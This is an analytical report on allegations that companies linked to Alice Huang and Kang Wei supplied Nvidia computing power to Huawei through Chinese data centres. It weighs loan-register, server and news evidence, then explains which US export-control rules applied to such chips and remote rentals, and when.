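Kang's presence at the ceremony is fairly strong evidence that he knew Huawei was a customer or was about to become one. It is weaker evidence that he negotiated the deal, since investors and other guests also attend ceremonies. His explanation would help, but Reuters could not reach him.

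### The state-backed data-centre business

The Shenzhen site was a small part of Kang Wei's reported business. In mid-November 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into the rest, which Hindustan Times carried as *Alice Huang’s Husband Built a Data-Center Empire Backed by the Chinese State* (2026). The Journal reviewed Chinese public records, including corporate filings and official announcements. It found that companies run by Kang were linked to more than $9 billion in proposed investments between 2021 and 2024, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help* (2026). Chinese government bodies that wanted more computing capacity for AI supported all of these proposals.

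Kang could not have paid for this himself. Diário do Centro do Mundo reports that WireScreen, a service that analyses Chinese business records, put his fortune at $90 million. That is about 1% of the proposed sum. Local state investors supplied most of the capital for the Liangshan project, which suggests how he managed without the money. This arrangement could give a local government a large data centre in its area and give the private partner a site to run without paying for most of it.

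Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Alice Huang chip network* that The New York Times traced $3.6 billion of Chinese state money to firms tied to Alice Huang's family. That figure covers a different set of companies from the Journal's $9 billion, so subtracting one from the other would not give the private share.

The $9 billion in NDTV's headline about Kang building a network is proposed investment. A Chinese data-centre project usually begins with an agreement between a company and a local government, and the government announces the total investment for all the planned phases. The partners then have to register a project company, pay in its capital, secure land and electricity, borrow, build and buy equipment. A project can shrink or stop at any of these steps, but the announced total stays in the records.

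The Songjiang data centre, with its planned investment of about 45 billion yuan, gives an idea of the gap. The 4 billion yuan that GLP paid for 50.1% of the company behind it in March 2021 values the whole company at about 8 billion:

4 ÷ 0.501 ≈ 8

At that point, the company's shares were worth less than a fifth of the headline sum. The comparison is rough because share value excludes debt and construction would take years more.

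Reported totals for proposed investment differ. Diário do Centro do Mundo reports that Kang Wei and Alice Huang closed at least four deals in 2022, for projects valued at about $11 billion. That is more than the Journal found for four years. The Journal may have counted only companies that Kang ran, or one figure may include later phases that the other leaves out. Neither figure is a good guide to how many buildings exist or how many chips are in them.

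"State-backed" is also a loose description. It can mean that a city fund bought shares to attract investment to its district, or that the central government was directing the business. The Journal's evidence fits the first reading better. NDTV notes that the records do not establish that Beijing ordered Megaspeed to obtain Nvidia processors, or that Megaspeed's chips reached Kang's sites. The Journal did report, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

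### From Kang Wei's conduct to Alice Huang's

Most of the evidence so far is about Kang Wei. El Financiero, retelling the Journal's investigation, says Alice Huang's job in the couple's business was to secure a flow of advanced chips. Connecting her to the Huawei agreement itself requires assuming that she knew about it or helped arrange it.

The best support for that assumption comes from people who know the couple, who said that she brought connections at Nvidia and among Chinese officials while he structured the deals and raised the money, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo. If so, they worked together, and she had good reason to know in general terms what the chips and the data centres were for. But by the same account, loans, guarantees and customer contracts were his side of the business, so she could have been a full partner without ever seeing the Huawei agreement.

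Even the contacts at Nvidia may have started with Kang. NDTV reports that he knew Jensen Huang from their earlier careers in video games. *Τη σύστησε στον CEO της Nvidia, γνώριζε για τη σχέση τους* (Σγούρδου, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article, reports that Kang introduced his wife to Jensen Huang and allegedly knew about the affair. Even if he did, that would not show what his wife knew about a data centre.

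The marriage is better evidence of a shared financial interest than of shared knowledge. Reuters describes Kang as Alice Huang's husband without qualification, while Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang's Husband Built A State-Backed Data-Centre Network In China* (2026) calls him her "reported husband" and says the claims about the couple remain unproven. Under Chinese law, what either spouse earns from business or investment during a marriage normally belongs to both, unless they have agreed otherwise. Alice Huang might therefore have gained from Hexi's profits even if she held no shares, but that would not show how much she knew about its business.

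Loan records could provide firmer evidence. When the owner of a private company personally guarantees its debts, Chinese banks often ask the owner's spouse to sign too. If Kang personally guaranteed a loan alongside Hexi, the bank's file might contain her signature.

Co-ownership of Hexi would have let her read its financial reports and the minutes of its shareholder meetings and ask to see its account books, as shareholders in any Chinese limited company can. Hexi's accounts should have mentioned a large guarantee, so she could have found out about the loans. The details of a contract between the Shenzhen data centre and Huawei would have been in another company's files, two levels further down, where she had no right to look. How likely she was to check also depends on her share, since someone who owns half of a family firm probably follows its main commitments more closely than someone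 who owns 2%.

Shared associates are the weakest of these ties, partly because there are so many of them. WireScreen's data, as Diário do Centro do Mundo reports them, link Kang and his associates to more than 800 companies between 2020 and 2024, in online games, ride-hailing and data centres. Huawei is one of China's largest technology companies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in every 200 such companies had Huawei as its main customer. Among 800 companies one would expect about four, and the chance of finding at least one would be

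1 − (199/200)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A search of the whole network would therefore probably find a connection to Huawei, whether or not anybody in it was trying to supply Huawei with Nvidia computing power. The Financial Times traced a network of companies that it says moved Nvidia chips into China. In Stanciuc's summary, it reported that the companies were "not necessarily aware of the full picture". If that is true of companies that handled the chips, it could easily be true of a shareholder several steps away.

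The Shenzhen connection is closer than a coincidental one would be, because Hexi reportedly took on the data centre's debts and Kang Wei reportedly watched the agreement with Huawei being signed. Both facts make it more likely that Hexi's founder knew whom the data centre was serving. They also make it somewhat more likely that Alice Huang knew, though the effect is smaller and depends mostly on whether she was still an active owner of Hexi at the time.

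## Hardware records and whether Nvidia chips served Huawei

Century Longteng, the developer that controlled the Shenzhen data centre, began buying Nvidia chips in 2023, according to Calibre800's account of a CNBC report. CNBC said it was unclear whether the data centre acquired any. The chips' model, number, seller and installation site remain unknown.

Whether Nvidia chips served Huawei is the weakest part of the allegation, and CNBC's wording goes further than the chip purchases support. According to Patrika (2026), a Hindi-language news site that summarised CNBC's report, documents indicate that companies linked to Alice Huang helped get Nvidia's computing power to Huawei. CNBC may have based that wording on three findings: Century Longteng bought Nvidia chips, it controlled a data centre, and the data centre's main customer was Huawei Cloud. All three could be true even if no Nvidia chip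 was ever used for Huawei.

A simpler explanation for why the purchases began in 2023 is that the developer, Century Longteng, probably bought the chips for a server-rental business it started that year. The rental company, Century Litong, is a "preferred cloud partner" of Nvidia. AsiaOne reports that a 2023 disclosure by Lettall Electronic, which later bought Century Litong outright, named a data centre in Shanghai as a location for the business. This is a guess, but it accounts for the date without involving Huawei or Shenzhen.

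Huawei could still have used those chips, because a customer can rent a server in Shanghai from anywhere in China. CNBC's claim about computing power would then be consistent with its uncertainty about the Shenzhen site. But the shareholdings in Shenzhen Yifeng, which make up most of Tesari's published work, would show only that the two sides already did business together. Evidence of the supply itself would have to come from a rental contract, and none has surfaced.

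Patrika dates the documents to 2019, when Alice Huang was working in Hong Kong, but that date more likely applies to only one document, which concerns where she lived. Century Longteng did not yet exist in 2019, so documents from that year could not record the supply.

### The servers Bloomberg traced to Shanghai

The day after CNBC's report, Bloomberg published much firmer evidence about hardware in a different city. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing put up 193 servers as loan security in January 2025, according to documents filed with the Chinese authorities. Alice Huang founded Shanghai Longteng in 2015. It is a separate company from Century Longteng, so these servers do not contain the chips that Century Longteng began buying in 2023, unless one company sold them to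 the other.

The 193 servers included:

- 22 Dell machines with Nvidia's H800 chips
- 52 Super Micro machines with H100 and H200 chips

Techzine does not identify the processors in the remaining 119 machines. According to the documents, the hardware was in a Shanghai data centre that Bloomberg had previously linked to Megaspeed, mainly through investor presentations and other company material.

The Dell machines have the most detailed history. One person, who asked not to be named, told Bloomberg that Aperia Cloud Services, an official Nvidia cloud partner based in Singapore, originally bought them. Filings are the evidence for where the machines ended up, but EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) notes that Bloomberg said it was unclear how Longteng obtained them.

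The H800 is a slightly odd choice for a Singapore buyer. Nvidia designed it with slower connections between chips than the H100 has, so that it could keep selling to China under the US rules of the time. A company in Singapore could normally have bought the H100. Aperia may have had a Chinese user in mind from the start, or it may have bought stock cheaply after Washington tightened the rules in late 2023 and Nvidia could no longer ship the H800 to China. The purchase date and price would help show which explanation is right, but neither is public.

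Techzine reports that Dell said it stopped all sales and support to Aperia International in February 2025 because of concerns about chip smuggling. That was a month after the Shanghai company pledged the servers. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chips being diverted. Nvidia has since said Aperia was no longer an active customer by the time its chief executive was arrested, and has removed Aperia from its public list of partners. Aperia denies wrongdoing. It declined to comment by phone and did not answer emailed questions about the hardware or its ties to Alice Huang.

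Techzine begins by describing a network "with Huang at the center" that acquired smuggled hardware, but ends by saying that her personal involvement in buying the servers has not been established. The later statement reflects Bloomberg's findings more accurately. Huang sold her shares in the company in 2017, more than seven years before it pledged the machines. Li's column cites people who say she remained in control, but controlling the company would not show that she knew where the 22 servers came from.

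### Newer chips at the same site

Bloomberg returned to the Shanghai data centre, known as the Yangtze River Delta Project, on 27 November, and The Business Times carried its report as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72 as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The GB300 NVL72 is a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

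A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte at first declined to name the original buyer. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that the company later traced the equipment to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte said it had shipped the racks there under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

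Gigabyte's reply makes the identification more convincing. Someone filling in a loan form could have invented or miscopied a serial number, but this one belongs to a real rack that Gigabyte says it sold. The reply does not prove that the rack is in Shanghai or explain how it would have got there from Malaysia.

The loan is also surprisingly large for one rack. It comes to about $194,000 for each of the 72 chips, compared with at most about $56,000 a chip for the servers in Reuters' records. Blackwell Ultra chips cost more than older ones, but probably not three times as much, so the lender may well have had other security.

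Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed and described the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang* (2026). When Megaspeed described its largest data centre to investors in 2024, it showed them an artist's impression of the Shanghai project but did not name the country. These links make the Shanghai hardware relevant to the US investigation of Megaspeed, but they do not connect it to Huawei Cloud.

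### What Reuters found in the central-bank records

Reuters searched dozens of filings in a register that China's central bank runs, and found up to 764 AI servers and modules with a reported value of $270 million. They came from two groups of transactions:

| Company | Date | Equipment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century Litong | May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers under five leases | Declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, about $200 million |
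| Wuhu Century Longteng | April 2026 | 252 modules | Security for a $70 million loan from Ping An Bank |

The two amounts add up to $270 million, so Reuters apparently valued the modules at the amount of the loan. Banks usually lend less than the collateral is worth, so the modules may have been worth more than $70 million. But Open Magazine's *Alice Huang-linked firms tied to $301 million China AI hardware trail* (2026) explains that the figures cover equipment under financing and "not necessarily fresh spending or separate purchases". If a company refinances the same servers, their value appears twice.

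Something like this may have happened with Century Litong. Two of its deals each covered 128 servers, one worth up to $57.6 million and the other, financed by AVIC's arm, worth $57 million. They could cover two equal batches from one large order, or the same batch under two agreements. Reuters' phrase "up to 512" is consistent with either.

The filings also listed $31 million of networking equipment. An inventory for the Shanghai site listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards and 730 Nvidia BlueField-3 units, The Korea Times reports. These components move data between servers so that many servers can work on one job. They are not AI processors, and an operator can install them in servers that use another company's chips.

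Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server contains ten ConnectX-7 cards, so 10,000 cards would equip about 1,000 servers, nearly twice as many as all of Century Litong's leases cover. Either the Shanghai site had many more servers than Reuters found, or somebody was stocking cards for later use or resale.

The records don't show how or when the equipment entered China, whether any of the chips were barred from export there, or who used the equipment. Tencent was an obvious candidate because of its 2020 agreement with the district. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Tencent had never had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries, that its investment in Century Huatong was for games, and that it relies on data-centre hosting companies for its own services. Reuters accepted that the records do not show Tencent buying, renting or operating the servers. They don't show Huawei doing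 so either, and there is even less evidence of a link to Huawei, because nobody has reported an agreement between it and the Shanghai site.

### How a pledge register works

A lender that takes servers as security has a practical problem. The borrower keeps the machines and goes on using them, so nothing about them warns a second lender that somebody else already has a claim. The register solves this by making the claim public. For an ordinary loan, it works roughly like this:

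1. The borrower and the lender sign a contract that describes the equipment.
2. The lender enters both companies' names, the length of the arrangement and the description in the central bank's online system. For servers, the description often includes serial numbers.
3. Other lenders search under the borrower's name before they lend. If two of them have a claim on the same machine, the one that registered first normally gets paid first.
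4. The lender cancels the entry after the borrower repays, or the entry expires.

Leasing companies use the same system for a similar reason. A company that buys servers and leases them to Century Litong still owns them, and it registers that ownership so that Century Litong cannot sell the servers or borrow against them.

The central bank does not inspect the machines or check their value. The party making the entry is responsible for its accuracy. Lenders have a good reason to get serial numbers right, since they could lose their claim in court if the description is vague. They have less reason to care which processor a machine contains, as long as it would sell for enough. A serial number in the register is therefore fairly good evidence that the borrower had the machine, but poor evidence of what it was used for.

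Chinese banks often take a borrower's future income as security as well as its equipment, and record both in the register. An entry for income normally identifies the customer or contract that the money will come from. If the bank behind Shenzhen Yifeng's loans took the payments from Huawei Cloud as security, the register could name Huawei Cloud and perhaps give the date of the contract. This might be how Tesari found the contract. A search for Shenzhen Yifeng would also show whether the company had ever borrowed against servers, and possibly which ones.

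### Whether the counts overlap

Bloomberg reported 193 servers, and Reuters reported 764 servers and modules. These add up to 957, but the true total could be lower because the two counts may overlap.

The 193 servers Bloomberg reported are unlikely to overlap with Century Litong's 512. Leasing companies owned those 512, so a different company could not properly have pledged them in January 2025. Overlap with the 252 modules is more plausible. Li traces control of Wuhu Century Longteng to Longteng Intelligent Computing, the parent of the company that pledged the 193 servers. The group may have repaid the 2025 loans and borrowed again in 2026 against the same equipment, perhaps through the same subsidiary. If all 193 servers were among the 252 modules, the combined total would be 764.

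The New York Times counted nearly 400 servers. It compared serial numbers from central-bank filings with records on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times. The filings do not name Nvidia and describe the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". The machines with H100 and H200 chips went to Wuhu Century Longteng and another operator, Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. Wuhu Century Longteng also pledged the 252 modules Reuters reported, so the two investigations probably counted some of the same equipment.

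Adding all three counts gives about 1,350 machines, which is almost certainly too many. If the Times' 400 include both the 252 modules and Bloomberg's 193 servers, adding Century Litong's 512 gives about 910. Comparing serial numbers would quickly show how much the counts overlap, but the news organisations have not published their lists.

A manufacturer's website gives a server's configuration when it left the factory, and a later owner could have replaced the processors. Doing so in hundreds of expensive machines would be unusual, so the Times' identifications are probably right for the great majority. The Straits Times also carries Super Micro's statement that it does not do business with the companies linked to Alice Huang and her family. That is compatible with the findings, because servers often pass through several distributors. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking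 into them.

### What "989 PFLOPs" suggests about the chips

One record Reuters found contains a clue to which processors were used. It lists the combined computing power of the 1,024 graphics processors in one of Century Litong's 128-server batches in Shanghai as "989 PFLOPs".

FLOPs here means floating-point operations per second, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A teraflop (TFLOP) is a trillion of them per second, and a petaflop (PFLOP) is a thousand teraflops. Dividing the total by the number of chips gives the speed of one:

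989 PFLOPs ÷ 1,024 = 0.966 PFLOPs, or 966 TFLOPs per chip

Nvidia publishes a speed for each of its chips. The usual figure for comparing AI chips is for 16-bit numbers, a fairly rough format that is accurate enough for most AI training. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.)

| Nvidia chip | Published 16-bit speed of one chip | Total for 1,024 chips |
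|---|---|---|
| H20, a slower version for China | 148 TFLOPs | 152 PFLOPs |
| A100, from 2020 | 312 TFLOPs | 319 PFLOPs |
| H800, H100 and H200, in the versions for eight-chip servers | 989 TFLOPs | 1,013 PFLOPs |
| B200, from the Blackwell generation | about 2,250 TFLOPs | about 2,300 PFLOPs |

Only the third row comes close. It is about 2% too high, but there is a likely reason for the gap. Computer memory traditionally counts in steps of 1,024 instead of 1,000, and somebody may have used 1,024 to convert teraflops into petaflops. The sum then comes out exactly:

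1,024 chips × 989 TFLOPs ÷ 1,024 = 989 PFLOPs

Somebody may also have copied Nvidia's figure for a single chip and written the wrong unit after it. Both mistakes start from 989 TFLOPs per chip, the published speed of the H800, H100 and H200. These chips belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

The calculation cannot distinguish between the H100, H800 and H200, because all three do 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed. They differ in other ways: the H200 has more memory than the H100, and the H800 has slower connections to other chips. US rules have treated the three differently at different times, so whether an export was lawful depends on the model, the date and any licence. The companies also reported the figure themselves. The record does not include the number format, so a different chip could have produced a similar total in a less precise format, although the matching digits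 make that improbable.

Serial numbers point to the same group of chips, Nvidia's Hopper line. Bloomberg found H800, H100 and H200 chips in other servers at the Shanghai data centre, and the Times found H100s and H200s in the wider network. Century Litong's 1,024 processors were therefore quite likely Hopper chips too, though Reuters did not draw that conclusion.

### Where the machines were and who used them

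| Investigation | Company that had the machines | Reported location |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC and Tesari | Century Longteng | Unknown |
| Bloomberg, 13 November | A subsidiary of Longteng Intelligent Computing | Shanghai |
| Reuters | Century Litong | Shanghai for four of the five leases |
| Reuters | Wuhu Century Longteng | Not stated in the filing |
| Bloomberg, 27 November | Shanghai Shuoyao and Shanghai Kezhan | Shanghai |
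| The New York Times | Wuhu Century Longteng, Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng and a third company | Anhui, Shanghai and Inner Mongolia |

Most of the machines with a known location were in Shanghai, more than 1,000 kilometres from Shenzhen. No known record places an Nvidia processor in the Shenzhen data centre or lists Huawei as the user of a server at any of the sites.

Two batches could in principle have been in Shenzhen: the equipment under Century Litong's fifth lease and the 252 modules, whose location the documents omitted, according to China Money Network. Neither is a strong candidate. Century Litong probably no longer belonged to Century Longteng when it signed the fifth lease. Wuhu Century Longteng has its own data centre to fill, and the modules' loan dates from April 2026, more than two years after the alleged supply to Huawei.

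CNBC dates the alleged supply to around December 2023, but the earliest dated financing arrangement in these records is from May 2024. A company may own servers for months before it borrows against them, so some of this equipment could have been running in 2023, though the filings do not show that it was.

The servers' location in Inner Mongolia is very weak evidence that they served Huawei. Huawei has a large data centre near Hohhot, the region's capital, but Inner Mongolia is bigger than France and Germany combined, and many Chinese companies build data centres there because land and electricity are cheap.

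None of this rules out a supply to Huawei. Loan records list lenders and borrowers, and a customer who rented a server for six months would usually not appear in them. Huawei was therefore unlikely to be named in these filings even if it had been a customer, so its absence is only weak evidence against the allegation. The absence of Nvidia machines in Shenzhen from the filings is somewhat stronger evidence, because Shenzhen Yifeng borrowed to build its data centre and lenders like to take expensive equipment as security. But it isn't clear that any of the news organisations searched for Shenzhen Yifeng by name.

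### Why Huawei might want Nvidia computing power

Huawei makes its own AI processors, called Ascend, and has enough of them to fill very large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that the data centre near Hohhot has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, all of it from two Ascend models. The 1,024 processors in Century Litong's record would add a little over 1% to that. Renting a few hundred Nvidia servers would therefore hardly help Huawei today if it only wanted more computing power.

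The following reasons are conjecture, since Huawei has not explained any such demand and nobody has produced internal documents about it.

Software is the most plausible reason Huawei would want Nvidia chips when it makes its own, called Ascend. Programmers usually write AI code with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which work only on Nvidia's chips. Moving a program to Ascend can take engineers weeks or months, and the program may run slowly or give slightly different results at first. A cloud company that offered only Ascend would lose customers who did not want to do this work. Huawei Cloud's public catalogue has included servers with older Nvidia chips, such as the V100 and T4, so it would not have been renting out a competitor's hardware for the first time.

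A shortage of Ascend chips may also have given Huawei a reason to rent Nvidia servers. In late 2023 Huawei was only beginning to deliver its Ascend 910B in quantity, and other Chinese companies wanted it to replace the Nvidia chips they could no longer buy. Keeping Ascend chips for its own cloud left Huawei with fewer to sell, and renting Nvidia servers would have eased the shortage. This reason fits the alleged date better than 2026, when Huawei has much more of its own hardware.

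Lower electricity use is another possible reason to prefer Nvidia chips. Epoch AI puts the power supply for the computing equipment near Hohhot at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's figure probably includes storage and networking outside the servers, so the comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's advantage, but it still suggests that Ascend chips need noticeably more power for the same work. Bloomberg's reporting on the Shanghai site supports this. Slashdot notes that construction plans there set an energy-efficiency target that Chinese chips such as Huawei's would have struggled to meet. The difference in power use could matter in a city like Shenzhen, where electricity is more expensive than in Inner Mongolia.

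Huawei's chip designers might also have wanted Nvidia machines to test their own products against. That would take only a handful of servers, so it would be an unlikely reason to become the main customer of a whole data centre.

Huawei also had good reasons not to use Nvidia computing power. It tells Chinese customers that Ascend can replace Nvidia, and relying on Nvidia servers for important work would undermine that sales pitch. Huawei would also risk losing access suddenly if US authorities acted against the supplier. Its headquarters are in Shenzhen, so it had reason to rent data-centre space there even without Nvidia hardware. Huawei's motive for wanting Nvidia chips makes the allegation believable, but most large Chinese cloud companies had the same motive in 2023, so it does little to show that Huawei got them from this data centre.

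## What US export law forbade and when

If the chips reached China lawfully, renting their computing power to Huawei in December 2023 was probably legal under US law. Whether anyone broke the rules depends on which chip it was, when it changed hands, who received it, and whether the customer bought the hardware or only rented time on it. The chip and the deal's terms are unknown for the Shenzhen data centre that CNBC reported on. International Business Times' *Alice Huang Held Stake in Data Center Network* (2026) reported that the investigation had found no evidence of unauthorised transfers of Nvidia chips.

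### How the rules reach a server in China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These rules still apply to an American product after its first sale abroad, and they also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology. Nvidia's AI chips are among those foreign products because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using American designs, software and tools. A company in Shanghai can therefore break US export law without dealing with an American, although the US government can do little about it while the people responsible stay in China.

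The regulations cover these movements:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China.
- An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what for, within one foreign country.

A Chinese company may need a US licence to sell a controlled server to another Chinese company, even if the server stays in China (an "in-country transfer").

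### Which chips needed a licence for China

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the rule as covering advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

A chip fell under the 2022 rule if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to have a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H100 at 16 bits:

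989 × 16 = 15,824

The A100 scores 4,992, so it only just qualified. Nvidia then brought out the A800 and H800, which have the same scores but exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second. Because these chips did not meet the condition on data exchange, Nvidia could sell them to most Chinese customers without a licence.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that condition in rules it described as reinforcing the controls of a year earlier. The new rules restricted data-centre chips on the score alone, so they covered the A800 and H800. The change was due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied it to Nvidia's chips from 23 October. Whether an H800 shipment that arrived in China in those weeks was legal could therefore depend on the exact day and the seller.

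Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368, just under one of the new rule's lower thresholds of 2,400. It therefore did not need a licence until the government imposed that requirement by letter.

| Date | Change for sales to China |
|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | The A100 and H100 need a licence |
| October to November 2023 | The A800 and H800 need one too |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs one |
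| August 2025 | Commerce starts granting licences for the H20, after Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts judging applications for the H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal |

The H200 came out after the October 2023 rule and has the same score as the H100, so it has always needed a licence. The January 2026 policy applies to chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit. It covers the H100 and H200 but not Blackwell chips such as the B200. The policy improved exporters' chances of getting a licence, but they still needed one.

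This was still the position in early December 2026. In its latest rule, published in November, BIS states that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China require a licence. The 2026 policy did not legalise earlier shipments. Anyone who sent an H200 to China without a licence in 2024 broke the rules, even if Commerce would have approved the same sale in 2026.

### What Huawei's listing forbids

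The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, and added many Huawei Cloud companies by name in August 2020. Whether most Chinese buyers need a licence depends on the chip, but Huawei needs one for everything subject to the export regulations, including the H800, which unlisted Chinese companies could buy without a licence in spring 2023. Megaspeed has faced much the same restriction since Commerce listed it in November 2026. No American company, including Nvidia, can sell it technology without a licence (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*).

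In 2020 BIS widened the restriction on Huawei to cover more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Buying Nvidia chips in Taiwan or through a Chinese middleman therefore does not avoid the restriction.

The listing applies when Huawei is the buyer, a recipient or the end user of an item. The regulations define an end user as someone abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods. A customer who logs in to a server from another building uses it but has not obviously received it. The listing clearly covers selling Huawei the server, but it is doubtful that it covers renting Huawei computing power.

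Some arrangements fall in between. Suppose Huawei rented 50 servers for its sole use, kept them in a locked room that only its staff could open, and installed its own software on them. Prosecutors could argue that Huawei had received those machines, whatever the contract called the deal. That would be much harder to argue if the data centre's own staff ran the servers and Huawei only sent jobs to them.

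Renting Huawei an empty hall with power and cooling would not breach the listing, because the regulations do not control a building in Shenzhen.

### Whether renting counts as an export

BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where sending the hardware would have needed a licence. The reasoning is that the provider sells a service and keeps the machine.

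On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance that narrowed this a little. BIS warned that a company might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train AI models for a Chinese company, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with such training could also need a licence. The guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial rental, and it came about 17 months after the alleged supply to Huawei.

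A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licences for using controlled hardware over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In June 2026 two House members introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Its sponsors said customers could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Lawmakers' repeated proposals of such bills suggest that renting was not already illegal.

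### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap itself with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a week after CNBC's report. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give a Chinese-headquartered company a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

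Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million. In H100 or H800 chips that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. A batch like Century Litong's 1,024 processors would score about 16 million if they were chips of this type, so renting all of it to one Chinese customer would pass the threshold. Splitting the servers between buildings would not necessarily help, since the rule adds up data centres that work together as one system.

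The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes what it does with chips it already has. Operators that were serving Chinese companies on this scale before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If the Shenzhen data centre were still renting a large number of Nvidia chips to Huawei, it would face that deadline.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly had in mind data centres in third countries, however, rather than in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the example of a data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese customer. The text covers data centres "wherever located", but anyone sending these chips to China already needed a licence.

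Whether earlier rentals were legal is still open to some argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Using a loophole normally means staying within the letter of the law. But Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about whether past arrangements were legal. Commerce may want to be able to treat some of them as violations, perhaps where a supplier installed chips abroad specifically for one Chinese company. A defendant could answer that BIS itself had said since 2009 that such services were outside its rules.

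### What prosecutors would have to prove

BIS can fine a company for shipping controlled goods without a licence, even by honest mistake. The maximum fine is about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger. A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, which means the person knew their conduct was unlawful, even if they didn't know which regulation they were breaking. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

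Some prohibitions apply only to people with "knowledge", which under the regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge from evidence that a person deliberately avoided finding out, as when a dealer suspects that a customer will send servers to China and takes care not to ask.

General Prohibition Ten is particularly relevant to data centres. It bars anyone from buying, financing, storing, using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. It can therefore make an otherwise lawful server rental illegal because of how the server was exported.

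### An H800 server bought lawfully in spring 2023

Suppose a Chinese data-centre company bought an eight-chip H800 server in April 2023 and rented it to Huawei that December. The purchase was lawful if neither the buyer nor anyone else due to receive the server was on the Entity List. The October 2023 rule did not make it illegal to keep the server or continue using it. On BIS's long-standing view, the rental was a service that the regulations did not cover. Probably nobody would have committed an offence.

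The company would, however, have needed a licence in April if it had bought the server on Huawei's behalf, planning from the start to pass it on. So would a seller who knew about the plan. Prosecutors would look for emails about Huawei from before the purchase, or an order that matched Huawei's specifications.

It would also change if the company handed the server over to Huawei in December, because an in-country transfer to a listed company would need a licence. By then even a sale to an ordinary Chinese company would have needed one, because the H800 had come under the general chip rule.

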